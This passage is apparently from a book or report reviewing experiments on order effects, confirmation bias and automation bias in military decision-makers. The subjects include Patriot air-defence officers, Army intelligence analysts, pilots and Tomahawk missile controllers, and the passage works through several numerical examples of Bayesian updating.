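Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick (1993), in *Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment*, used a paper-and-pencil task to study information order together with response mode, which is whether people estimate a probability after every item or only once, at the end. The model predicts that the order effect depends on the response mode, and the officers' judgments supported this prediction.

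The interaction is more informative than a recency effect alone. Officers might favour the last item because they have half forgotten the first, or because they reasonably think newer radar data is more accurate. Neither possibility obviously explains why the effect would depend on how often officers are asked for a numerical estimate. The belief-adjustment model does explain this, because it attributes the error to revising beliefs step by step.

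A paper task leaves out the moving display, the other aircraft and the decision to fire. *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1992) studied officers who operate the Patriot missile system. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) describes an experiment in the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified the aircraft differently and took different engagement actions. The order also affected their estimates of how likely an aircraft was to be hostile.

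The difference in actions matters because a shift in probability does not always change what people do. In the earlier example of the belief-adjustment model, the same evidence in two different orders led to final beliefs of 32 and 68 per cent. Suppose these are an officer's estimates of the probability that an aircraft is hostile. An officer who fires only above 90 per cent will hold fire after either order, but one who fires above 60 per cent will fire after the order that led to 68 per cent and not after the other. A small order effect near the threshold for firing can therefore do more harm than a large one far from it.

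The experiments may also have strengthened the recency effect they measured. The prediction they tested, as Adelman and colleagues describe it, applies to people who state a probability after each piece of information. An officer in combat has no reason to do this every time the screen changes. If being asked for a probability encourages people to revise their judgment step by step, as the paper-and-pencil result suggests, recency may be weaker in an ordinary control room than in the experiments. The officers' actions are better evidence on this point than their estimates, because deciding whether to fire is part of their job.

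### When officers can explain the latest fact away

In one of the simulator studies, the model predicted recency, but the officers showed primacy.

Adelman and colleagues explain that officers interpret each new fact in light of what they already think is happening, rather than only adding up the facts. Adelman states in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a summary of the Patriot research, that experienced personnel can reinterpret the same information when it arrives in a different order, and so reach a different conclusion. They show a recency effect when they cannot explain away the latest fact, and a primacy effect when they can.

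For example, suppose an aircraft flies along a corridor for friendly traffic and then leaves it. An officer who already thinks the aircraft is friendly may assume that the pilot is avoiding a storm or has a damaged engine, and hardly change the judgment. If the aircraft instead starts jamming the officer's radar, a friendly explanation is much harder to find, and the officer may abandon the earlier belief completely. An officer who first sees the aircraft outside the corridor and thinks it hostile can likewise interpret its later entry as an attempt to hide.

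The belief-adjustment model assumes that each fact has a fixed strength and that a person's current belief determines only how much weight the fact gets. On this account, people explain facts away, so their current belief also changes the strength. The table uses the earlier example of the operator who starts with a belief of 0.5 that the vehicle is a launcher and hears from the patrol (+0.6) and the villager (−0.6). It shows the result when the operator explains away part of whichever message comes second.

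| Share of the second message explained away | Final belief, report then call | Final belief, call then report | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.68 | Recency |
| Three-eighths | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Half | 0.56 | 0.44 | Primacy |
| Five-sixths | 0.72 | 0.28 | Primacy |

With these numbers, explaining away a little over a third of the second message is enough to turn recency into primacy. The table also suggests why an experiment might find no average order effect even though order strongly affects every participant. If half the operators explain away none of the second message and half explain away five-sixths of it, the average beliefs in the two orders are 0.52 and 0.48, although each operator's belief differs by about 0.4 between the orders.

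Explaining a fact away is correct only when there is some evidence for the explanation. Suppose half of hostile aircraft in a friendly corridor eventually leave it, and so do 10 per cent of friendly ones, because of weather, damage or mistakes. A hostile aircraft is then five times as likely to leave as a friendly one, a likelihood ratio of 5. An officer who discounts this further because bad weather is possible counts the weather twice, since the 10 per cent already includes it. But if the officer can see a storm across the corridor, perhaps 40 per cent of friendly aircraft would leave it today, and the ratio falls to 1.25.

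A weakness of the account is that an ingenious person can explain almost anything, so a researcher who finds primacy could always conclude afterwards that the officers must have explained the last fact away. A strict test would have other officers rate in advance how easily each fact could be explained away, then use the ratings to predict the direction of the order effect. Adelman reports that the simulator research supports the account for both individuals and two-person teams, so working with a colleague does not reliably prevent reinterpretation.

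Research on US Navy personnel gives the account some independent support. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarizes studies of people who had served an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles. Participants began assessing an aircraft by guessing its type, such as a commercial airliner. Each type came with a set of expectations, which Liebhaber and Feher call a template, about features such as origin, altitude and radar signature. When a fact did not fit the template, participants offered an explanation in about 36 per cent of cases. Some attributed the odd reading to another cause, and others inferred an intention that would account for it. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone switched to a different template because of conflicting data.

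That looks like strong primacy, but the participants did respond to contrary facts. A single unexpected value on one of the six most important cues often changed their rating of how threatening the aircraft was. Someone can still think an aircraft is an airliner while becoming more worried about it. Whether an experiment shows primacy or a strong response to the latest fact may therefore depend on whether participants are asked only what the aircraft is or how dangerous it is.

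In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson start from the idea that human belief has a "coherence foundation", meaning that people look for a set of beliefs that fit together. People may reinterpret a late fact to fit the existing story, which can produce a primacy effect, or the fact may make a different story fit better, which can produce a recency effect. A theory of this kind therefore needs to specify in advance how well each fact fits each story.

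### Bias or pattern matching

If experienced officers interpret facts as parts of a story, it is less clear that they are making a mistake when order affects their judgment. Some researchers have argued that apparent order bias in trained people is really pattern matching, in which a person recognizes a situation by its resemblance to earlier ones. The order of events can be part of the pattern. For example, an aircraft that identifies itself as friendly and then turns towards a base is behaving differently from one that turns towards the base and identifies itself when challenged, even though the individual facts are the same.

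Marvin Cohen raised a broader version of this objection in two chapters of Klein's collection *Decision Making in Action* (1993). He questioned how researchers identify errors in decisions, why the errors occur and how much they affect results. He set out six challenges to what he called the rationalist view of bias and proposed a naturalistic alternative. The question of how to identify errors is the most troublesome for the Patriot studies, because a departure from Bayes' rule counts as an error only if the researcher's version of the problem is the one the officer faces.

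An experiment that only reverses the order of the facts cannot settle this dispute. Suppose officers in a simulator see the same facts about an aircraft in two orders, and more of them call it hostile when its turn towards the base comes last. That result would be consistent with a bias towards the latest information.

It would not rule out pattern matching, however. When people remember an event, they often fill in gaps and adjust details to fit the kind of event they think it was. An officer who recognizes a familiar pattern may do the same with facts on a display, changing how the officer interprets or even remembers the other facts. Judgments would then depend on order in much the same way as they would with a bias in weighting. Both explanations predict that the officer's answer will change with the order of the evidence, so observing that change does not show which explanation is correct.

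A different design could show whether an officer is responding to the pattern of events or to the order in which reports arrive. The experimenter could keep the order of events the same and vary only the order in which the officer receives reports of them, each marked with the time of the event. An officer who is matching the pattern of events should reach the same conclusion whichever report arrives first. If the conclusion changes, the officer is responding to the order of delivery, which usually contains no information about the aircraft.

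In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), family physicians read about a patient with a past lung cancer, a new but passing neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan. They estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. They thought the attack less likely when the description ended with the cancer history than when it began with it, although the cancer had occurred before the disturbance in both versions. More experienced physicians showed the same recency effect as less experienced ones.

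Pattern matching explains that result poorly, though a reader might still assume that a writer puts an important fact last for a reason. The physicians also showed recency when they gave only one estimate, at the end. The belief-adjustment model predicts this only when the items are complex. A medical history is probably complex enough, but almost any real battlefield report might be too. If so, a display on which operators enter only one judgment, at the end, may do little to prevent recency.

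Researchers can also test whether an order effect is an error by controlling how often each kind of target appears in a task. *The relation between order effects and frequency learning in tactical decision making* (1998) reports three experiments of this kind. Participants saw sequences of events and learned very accurately how common each outcome was (its base rate). They did not fully learn how likely an outcome was after a particular combination of evidence, because recency distorted their decisions during learning. Recency also affected their later ratings of belief, even when they used the base rates correctly.

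An earlier paper, *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, likewise found order effects in decisions during learning and in ratings of belief afterwards. These results suggest that order effects do not merely reflect ignorance of how common each possibility is. An operator could know exactly how many long vehicles in a district are launchers and still give too much weight to the last message. However, on a tactical task of this sort, recency effects can shrink and then disappear as training continues, which would be hard to explain if they were a fixed feature of human reasoning.

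### Early and late cues in soldiers' threat assessments

A later Army experiment examined when soldiers change their minds. In *The Influence of Expertise and Decision Environment on Collective Hypothesis Generation*, Leins, Leonard and colleagues (2018) studied 115 soldiers, 64 of them with relevant deployment experience, in groups of three or four. Each group assessed the risk in a picture. Up to four new details then appeared, one every six seconds, and the sequence ended early if someone stopped it to change the assessment. One of the four details was highly informative, such as disturbed earth that might conceal a bomb. The others were of little value, such as a change in the height of a wall. The informative detail came second in half the scenarios and third in the rest.

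Half the scenarios were military, and the other half were medical cases unfamiliar to the soldiers. Leins and colleagues counted a change of assessment as on time if it came when the informative detail appeared. Experienced groups timed their changes better than inexperienced groups in the military scenarios but not in the medical ones, so their advantage was specific to the kind of situation they knew. This fits the idea that they used a stop rule, a habit of ending the search once a sufficiently informative cue appears.

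The order of the cues mattered less. Groups stopped sooner when the informative detail came earlier, but they were no more likely to stop on time. Experienced groups were more likely to stop on time in a military scenario than in a medical one, but only when the informative detail came late. The order had no detectable effect on how far groups raised or lowered their threat ratings.

That last result is consistent with the Patriot studies. The belief-adjustment model predicts a large order effect only when people must reconcile strong evidence on both sides, and the soldiers did not have to, because the less informative details were mostly neutral. The important cue also never came first or last, where primacy and recency should be easiest to see. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about how people recognize an important fact than about how they combine conflicting ones.

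The "on time" standard also favors stopping quickly. Unlike the researchers, the soldiers did not know that nothing important would follow the informative detail, so a group that waited six more seconds might have been sensibly checking for contrary evidence. On a real patrol, the value of waiting would depend on how dangerous a delay was and how often later details changed the assessment.

Leins and colleagues put groups under time pressure by telling them that they had two minutes for ten scenarios, although there were only four. Unexpectedly, the share of changes that came on time fell from 45 to 35 per cent, mainly because inexperienced groups delayed. In an earlier experiment with similar pictures, soldiers working alone had stopped sooner under pressure. Working in a group may therefore keep people from deciding on too little evidence but make them decide late. The groups' confidence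 was a poor guide to their timing. It averaged about 87 out of 100, and neither experience nor familiarity with the task affected it.

### From missile crews to drone operators

Drone operators also revise judgments about distant objects as reports arrive, so order probably affects them too, but it is harder to predict whether earlier or later reports will have more influence. A blurred picture of a vehicle on a farm can be explained in many ways, so on Adelman's account it should favour the operator's first belief. A clear picture of a missile leaving the farmyard has far fewer possible explanations and should overturn an earlier belief.

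None of these experiments tested a person supervising several unmanned vehicles, which could change the effect of message order. Suppose the operator reads the patrol's report about the farm, spends ten minutes keeping Drone 1 out of restricted airspace, and then receives the villager's call. The operator may have forgotten the details of the report, which would strengthen the recency effect. Alternatively, the operator may reopen the message log and judge all the messages together, which could produce a primacy effect if they are short and simple. A useful experiment would vary the interruption and access to the log as well as the order of the messages.

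Operators also partly choose the order in which they see evidence. In the Navy studies, people examined cues in a fairly fixed sequence, starting with where the aircraft came from and whether it had identified itself electronically. If drone operators have similar habits, rearranging incoming reports may affect them less than it affected officers in an experiment where someone else controlled the sequence. But the facts they habitually check first could then consistently influence their judgments more, and comparing two orders of incoming messages would not reveal this.

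If a computer labels an object "probable launcher" before the operator has looked at the picture, the operator may interpret later facts to fit that label. If the label appears afterwards, the operator may give it more weight because it came last. The Patriot experiments varied the order of facts about a target, so they don't show whether operators would judge better if a decision aid waited for them to look first.

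## Experiments on confirmation bias in reading a tactical picture

The experiments on order changed the sequence of the evidence and recorded people's judgments. To test for confirmation bias, researchers let people commit to a view of the tactical picture, meaning where the forces are and what they are about to do, and then study how those people treat later reports. The best-known military experiment of this kind used US Army intelligence analysts, who, like drone supervisors, judge distant events from reports they cannot check in person.

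### Army analysts and the enemy's route

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked where the enemy would attack. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, describe the design in more detail. The analysts worked in pairs, chose the most likely of three avenues of approach (the routes an attacking force could take) and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of intelligence and updated their judgment after each. Each round had 15 items, of which three supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. At the end, the pairs rated how far each of the 45 items supported or contradicted their preferred route, on a scale from −2 to +2.

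All the pairs received the same reports, but they did not all choose the same route. Whichever route they chose, their confidence was generally high and tended to rise. They usually recognized contrary evidence as contrary but gave it less weight than supporting evidence. They often treated it as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate deception.

The rise in confidence is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because there was a third route. Suppose a pair starts at 50 per cent for the northern route, 30 for the central one and 20 for the southern one, and that each supporting item is twice as likely if the enemy is using the route it points to as if the enemy is using either of the others. After one round with three items for the north and three for the centre, Bayes' rule puts the north at 61 per cent, because the southern route has fallen to 3 per cent. A pair that started with the centre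 at 50 and the north at 30 would become equally confident in the centre, so both pairs would be right to grow more confident even though they still disagreed.

That effect soon levels off. With these numbers it can never justify confidence above 62.5 per cent, however many balanced rounds follow, so a pair whose confidence kept climbing towards 90 would be making a mistake. The ratings of single items are better evidence, because they show that analysts gave less weight to reports against their route than to reports for it.

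These ratings concern how analysts weighed evidence, and accounts of the research seem to conflict on whether they also searched for it in a biased way. *Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams* (Chia, 2005) reports that when Tolcott's analysts could choose what to ask about, they consistently sought information that would confirm their first view rather than information that would best resolve the uncertainty. But Tolcott, in a paper in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (Collyer, 1992), recalls a follow-up experiment in which analysts who selected their own items paid more attention to disconfirming evidence than those who were given reports.

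Both findings could be true. An analyst may ask a question hoping for a "yes" and still take a "no" seriously because they asked for the answer. If so, an operator who can send a drone to look may treat an unwelcome image from the drone more fairly than an unwelcome message from someone else, even if the operator chose the target for a biased reason.

### Suspecting a trick

Dismissing a contrary report as deception can be reasonable, because armies do stage feints and an analyst who ignored that possibility would be easy to fool. Suppose an analyst expects an attack in the north and then hears of bridging equipment beside a river in the south. The table shows how the possibility of deception changes the report's likelihood ratio.

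| Assumption | Chance of the report if the attack is in the south | Chance if it is in the north | Likelihood ratio for the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Half of northern attacks include a convincing southern feint | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| The same, and real southern attackers hide their equipment well | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |

In the second row, the analyst is right to give the report much less weight. In the third, the report slightly favours the north, so the analyst can be correct even when reading contrary evidence as support.

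However, the same reasoning applies to reports that support the analyst's choice. If an enemy attacking in the south is just as likely to stage a feint in the north, analysts should discount northern reports by the same amount. Tolcott's pairs started with different routes and read the same reports, so any who suspected only the reports against their own choice needed a reason to expect feints on the routes those reports favored. A researcher could separate caution from bias by asking analysts, before any reports arrive, how likely a feint is on each route, and then checking whether they discount the reports accordingly.

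### The MITRE study

Cheikes and colleagues, at the research organization MITRE and George Mason University, tested whether Tolcott's result could be replicated and whether a structured method could reduce the bias. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the method, which is called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, rates every item against every hypothesis, and focuses on the evidence against each hypothesis.

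The 24 participants were employees of a large research company, and 12 of them had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. They did the task by email in two hours or less. It concerned an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in 1989, for which the US Navy had considered three causes: a mechanical rammer had pushed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a spark, or a crew member had hidden a device among the bags. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three causes after each round. Half filled in the grid as they read. The other half filled it in only at the end, so that the researchers could compare the ratings.

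The researchers arranged the evidence so that the rammer and the device seemed the most likely causes early on. The first two rounds contained no evidence against any cause. Later rounds included contrary evidence, mostly against those two, and by the researchers' own ratings, friction was the best-supported cause overall.

To test for biased weighting, Cheikes and colleagues compared each person's confidence in a cause with their ratings of the next round's evidence about it. The two rose together, with a combined correlation of 0.31. Participants reversed the direction of an item, for example by rating evidence against a cause as evidence for it, in only 14 of 984 ratings. They saw support or contradiction in irrelevant items more often, in 247 of 3,336 ratings, but these errors did not significantly favour the cause they believed in. As in Tolcott's study, people mostly recognised which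 way the evidence pointed but gave it more weight when it supported what they already believed.

The grid's effect on this bias depended on experience. The table gives the correlation between prior confidence and later ratings in each group.

| Participants | Grid while reading | Grid only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as analysts | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

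Among people without experience, the method was associated with a much weaker bias. Among experienced analysts it made no detectable difference, perhaps because their bias was already weaker. The figure of 0.77 comes from only five people, and Cheikes and colleagues had not selected participants for their experience, so the comparison is tentative and needs further testing.

The method also did little to weaken people's attachment to their first favourite. Average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 points among those who used the grid while reading and fell from 30 to 29 among the others, but individuals varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups still gave the rammer the most points at the end. Cheikes and colleagues call this a primacy effect and suggest that earlier experiments found recency because they used only a few pieces of evidence. The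 belief-adjustment model also predicts more primacy in long series.

A correlation between confidence and later ratings does not have to come from bias. Knowing a lot about naval guns might give a participant good reason both to find the rammer plausible from the start and to rate later evidence about ramming as stronger. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to vary first beliefs at random, by giving each participant early reports that favour either the rammer or friction, and then show everyone the same later evidence.

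### Analysts who weigh both sides

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) question how common the bias is among analysts. They note that much of the earlier research, including Tolcott's, used extremely small samples. They tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on short problems with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They designed the problems so that a person who counted only supporting evidence would choose different answers from one who counted only contrary evidence or weighed both.

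About 66 per cent of the participants weighed both supporting and contrary evidence, 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence and 15 per cent only on contrary evidence. No one showed a fourth pattern, which random guessing would have produced a quarter of the time, so the answers probably reflect real strategies. Most participants also responded properly to changes in the credibility of the evidence.

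This is good evidence that most of these people could combine conflicting evidence when someone had sorted it for them. Tolcott's analysts, however, had already chosen a route and had to decide for themselves how much each report mattered. An analyst could pass the Dutch test and still dismiss the villager who telephones about a drilling rig, because the evidence in that test was already marked on the page, so participants did not have to make the judgement that leads to such a dismissal.

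The layout of the grid may matter too. In a separate experiment, Dhami and colleagues tested 161 university staff and students. When the hypotheses stood in columns, as in Heuer's method, 62 per cent chose the answer consistent with counting only supporting evidence, compared with 39 per cent when the hypotheses stood in rows. Reading along a row lets a person consider all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next, which may be easier than judging several at once.

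### Choosing evidence from a display

An operator with too many reports to read has to choose which ones to use. *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (Cook and Smallman, 2008) studied this choice with naval analysts. According to *A Crowdsourced Study of Visual Strategies for Mitigating Confirmation Bias* (Chuanromanee and Metoyer), participants saw a hypothesis and eight pieces of evidence, each rated from 1 (least supportive) to 7 (most supportive), then picked and ranked the four most useful for evaluating the hypothesis. They tended to pick supporting evidence and rank it higher. A graphical display that spread the evidence along a horizontal line reduced the bias compared with plain text but did not remove it.

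This bias falls somewhere between biased search and biased weighting of evidence. The analysts had all eight items in front of them, so they had not failed to look for evidence, but they built their case mostly from items that supported the hypothesis. That is not always wrong, since those items may be the ones that best separate the hypothesis from its rivals. The possibility of deception matters little here, because the ratings had already established what each item meant.

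Chuanromanee and Metoyer repeated the task online with 540 people, who judged whether a book proposal was strong or weak. With plain text, the average rating of the chosen evidence was 5.30 for people considering whether the proposal was strong and 4.49 for those considering whether it was weak, where 4 is neutral. Of five graphical displays, the only one that clearly reduced the bias put red dots beside the evidence against the hypothesis and marked nothing else. However, the instructions also asked people which items supported their decision, so someone who accepted the hypothesis and followed the instructions by listing the reasons for it would have looked biased.

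Related work at the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2025 has so far reported results on other biases. In *Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts*, Livingston, Decker and colleagues asked people to choose among options with known consequences. In one problem, a sandstorm threatened tanks at two bases. Two of the options would each lose ten tanks in total, while a third would lose twelve but none at one of the bases. Choosing the third suggests a zero-risk bias, a preference for eliminating one risk completely even if the total loss is greater. Many choices fitted the biases under study, though not a majority, and adding graphs made no difference. The problems did not present evidence over time, so participants had no initial belief to protect. The same project includes a tank game on anchoring, which is closer to the analysts' task and which the researchers planned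 to report separately.

### Drone imagery

Very few experiments have tested confirmation bias in people who direct drone sensors or interpret the images. Hart, Banks and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Human Decision-Making when Controlling UAVs in a Search and Rescue Application* that researchers have studied piloting drones much more than the role of the sensor operator, whose reading of the imagery decides where a rescue team searches next. Their paper compares theoretical models of decision-making and does not test operators.

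Chia's study for the Singapore Armed Forces comes closest to testing confirmation bias in reading a tactical picture. Its main trials involved 48 officers, mostly majors, in teams of four. In the scenario, each team took over an armoured brigade whose commander had just died, and looked at a map of 64 squares with some enemy tanks marked. The scenario encouraged them to believe that their side outnumbered the enemy and that the marked tanks were the only ones. They had one drone flight left, which could take ten photographs, before they had to attack or withdraw. Each officer first chose ten squares to photograph on their own, and then the team agreed on ten.

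This design isolates biased search, because the drone never flew and nobody had a picture to misread. A team that photographs the known tanks will probably find tanks, which fits its belief, but it will learn little about whether there are others. Suppose six squares contain known tanks and a hidden company is equally likely to be in any of the other 58. A team that photographs ten of those 58 squares has a 17 per cent chance of finding the company. If it uses six of its ten photographs on the known tanks, the chance falls to 7 per cent. Those six photographs would still be useful if the tanks might have moved or might be decoys, so a researcher has to ask what each team hoped to learn before calling its search biased.

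In preliminary trials, Chia saw dominant members sway their teams' plans. A display of the differences between individual plans focused the discussion, but teams then neglected the reasons behind the squares they agreed on. This makes a shared mistake harder to catch, because four officers who have all accepted the same misleading story will tend to agree.

*A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*, which concerns intelligence analysis with several kinds of data, describes a further error that can arise in interpreting a picture. Someone might count an image as evidence for a preferred hypothesis and overlook that it supports another equally well. Suppose an operator thinks a long covered vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher, a drilling rig or a bus, and a new image is four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher or a rig as if it is a bus. The probability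 of a launcher should rise from 33 to 44 per cent. An operator who counts the image as evidence for the launcher alone would put it at 67 per cent. This operator has read the image correctly, and the only mistake is not giving the rig the same support as the launcher.

### Scripted cases and ordinary work

None of these experiments measured how often analysts or operators reach wrong conclusions in ordinary work. Neither study could count wrong answers, because Tolcott and colleagues balanced the evidence between two routes and nobody has established for certain what caused the Iowa explosion. They measured whether people treated evidence evenly. The researchers also wrote or arranged the material so that people would see strong evidence against their first belief, which may happen much less often at work.

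The harm done by sticking with a first belief depends on how often first beliefs are right. Suppose a contrary report turns up in 30 per cent of cases where the first belief is right and in 80 per cent of cases where it is wrong. If an experienced operator's first belief is right nine times in ten, it is still right 77 per cent of the time after a contrary report. In an experiment where only half of first beliefs are right, the figure is 27 per cent. An operator who never changed their mind would do fairly well in the first setting and badly in the second. Even in the first setting, though, a contrary report should lower the operator's confidence from 90 to 77 per cent, and an operator whose confidence stayed at 90 might skip a second look that the mission had time for.

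Measuring the error rate in ordinary work would require recording operators' first judgments as they made them and later checking what was on the ground, including in the many cases where nothing went wrong. Armed forces establish the facts most thoroughly after disasters such as the US strikes that killed civilians in Uruzgan and Kabul, and investigators study those cases because the first judgment was wrong.

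## Experiments on following a decision aid

The intelligence analysts formed their own first view of where the enemy would attack and then defended it, whereas a decision aid gives people a first view. To learn what people do when that view is wrong, researchers build a fault into an aid, keep the correct information available, and count how many people follow the aid anyway. The most useful experiments also include people who do the same task without the aid, to show whether the aid caused the mistakes or the task was hard.

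### Airline pilots and the computer's route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times.
- **On request:** the computer could also find a route once the pilot had specified how much turbulence and rain to accept.
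- **Automatic:** the computer did all of this, and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

| Pilots who... | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| took the computer's preferred route round the first storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| explored more than one route in detail for the first storm | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| passed the second storm on the more efficient side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

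All 30 pilots went north of the first storm, but most of those who sketched their routes stayed farther from it. Either distance was reasonable. The computer clearly helped with the second storm. Going south of it took about eight minutes longer because of headwinds and used about 3 per cent more fuel, and three of the sketching pilots never looked at the winds.

A third case exposed a weakness in the software, which treated the weather forecast as certain. The automatic version proposed a route between two severe storm cells in Texas, where summer storms can grow quickly and might have closed the gap. Cummings reports in a 2004 paper on automation bias that about 40 per cent of the pilots accepted the computer's poor plan.

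Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" a shallow explanation for such behaviour. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose it one leg at a time, which meant zooming in on the map. Near the first storm, they could see that one possible leg passed close to the forecast thunderstorms, which prompted them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly judged it on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. The researchers had made a similar oversight. They had predicted that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that this applied to the first storm.

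### Missed alerts and wrong instructions

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured omission and commission errors separately. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button for each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

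The aid gave no prompt at six events. Students using the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. At six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

The aid was 94 per cent reliable in announcing events, but students on average thought it was about 81 per cent reliable, so their errors did not come from overestimating it. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

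The full scores from this study give a more mixed picture than Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which presented the published version, by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. The last figure in the third row follows from the others by subtraction.

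| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct advice | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no alert | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events, but about six fewer on the twelve events where the aid was faulty. The aid would do harm overall if a mistake on one of those twelve events did more than about 1.8 times the damage of a mistake on an ordinary event.

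The difference between students with and without the aid may be larger than usual on the twelve events where the aid failed. Those events may have been unusually easy, since students without the aid handled nearly all of them correctly but only 82 per cent of the other 88. The scoring was also lenient, because any response to an event the aid did not flag, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it.

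In a follow-up, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so the result does not rule out a benefit from a colleague whose only job is to check.

### Showing a condition or commanding an action

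Designers can give a decision aid a status display, which shows a condition and leaves the response to the user, or a command display, which also shows what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) published the best-known comparison of the two, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots who encountered ice in flight. The right response depends on whether the ice is on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft. One display showed where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. When the information was correct, pilots did considerably better with either display than with none. When it was wrong, they did worse than with none, mainly because they followed the display even though it contradicted how the aircraft felt. Wrong information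 hurt their performance more when the display also recommended a response.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated command and control task. All the aids they tested improved decisions when the advice was right, but wrong advice reduced accuracy most among people whose aid had recommended a single best decision.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain report that Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should prefer status displays unless an aid is perfectly reliable. Taken literally, that rule is too strict. Suppose that pilots with a command display respond correctly 95 per cent of the time when the aid is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong, compared with 90 and 60 per cent for pilots with a status display. The command display then produces more correct responses overall if the aid is right more than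 80 per cent of the time. If a mistake made when the aid is wrong does five times as much damage as any other, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent.

In practice, a decision aid that describes a condition can come close to recommending an action. If an operator has orders to investigate every launcher, the label "probable launcher" leaves little to decide.

### Redirecting a missile in flight

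Cummings and Guerlain tested a decision aid's recommendation for controllers of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was developing and nobody had yet operated. A controller would be able to redirect the missile in flight or keep it circling until a target appeared. One strike might involve 128 missiles, and if a new target such as an air-defence launcher appeared, the controller would have to decide quickly which missile to send.

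They first drew a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. Automation creates shortcuts across the ladder, and a controller who takes one may skip the step where they would have used information the computer does not have, such as an intelligence forecast that another target will soon appear, or signs that one missile's communications are failing.

Cummings and Guerlain used the ladder to separate two parts of the task. Finding the missiles that could hit the new target means applying fixed rules about fuel and warheads, which a computer can do much faster than a person. Choosing the best of these missiles takes judgement, and the experiment tested whether the computer should help with this choice.

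The participants were 64 engineering students who had passed a quiz after about an hour and a half of training. They worked from a printed grid with missiles down the side and targets across the top. A time in a cell meant that the missile could reach that target, and showed how long the controller had left to redirect it. Each student made one decision with this plain grid and one with a version that also ranked three candidate missiles, using circles shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half the students, the ranked version came with intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

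Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but it made no significant difference to accuracy across all students. They generally chose the right missile when the ranking was right, but wrong answers became more common when the intelligence contradicted it (p = 0.024).

Students were just as fast when the ranking was wrong as when it was right. Students who noticed that the intelligence conflicted with the ranking would probably have needed time to resolve the conflict, so many may not have noticed it.

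For the next prototype, Cummings and Guerlain kept the computer's search for usable missiles but dropped the ranking. On the ten-level scale, recommending one missile is level 4 and narrowing the choice to the usable ones is level 3. Cummings and Guerlain instead rated the two parts of the task separately, giving level 7 to the search, which the computer does without being asked, and level 1 to the choice, which the controller makes alone.

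If a filter wrongly excludes a missile, the grid shows an empty cell, which gives the controller no reason to look again. A controller who distrusts a ranking, by contrast, can still see the other missiles that could reach the target.

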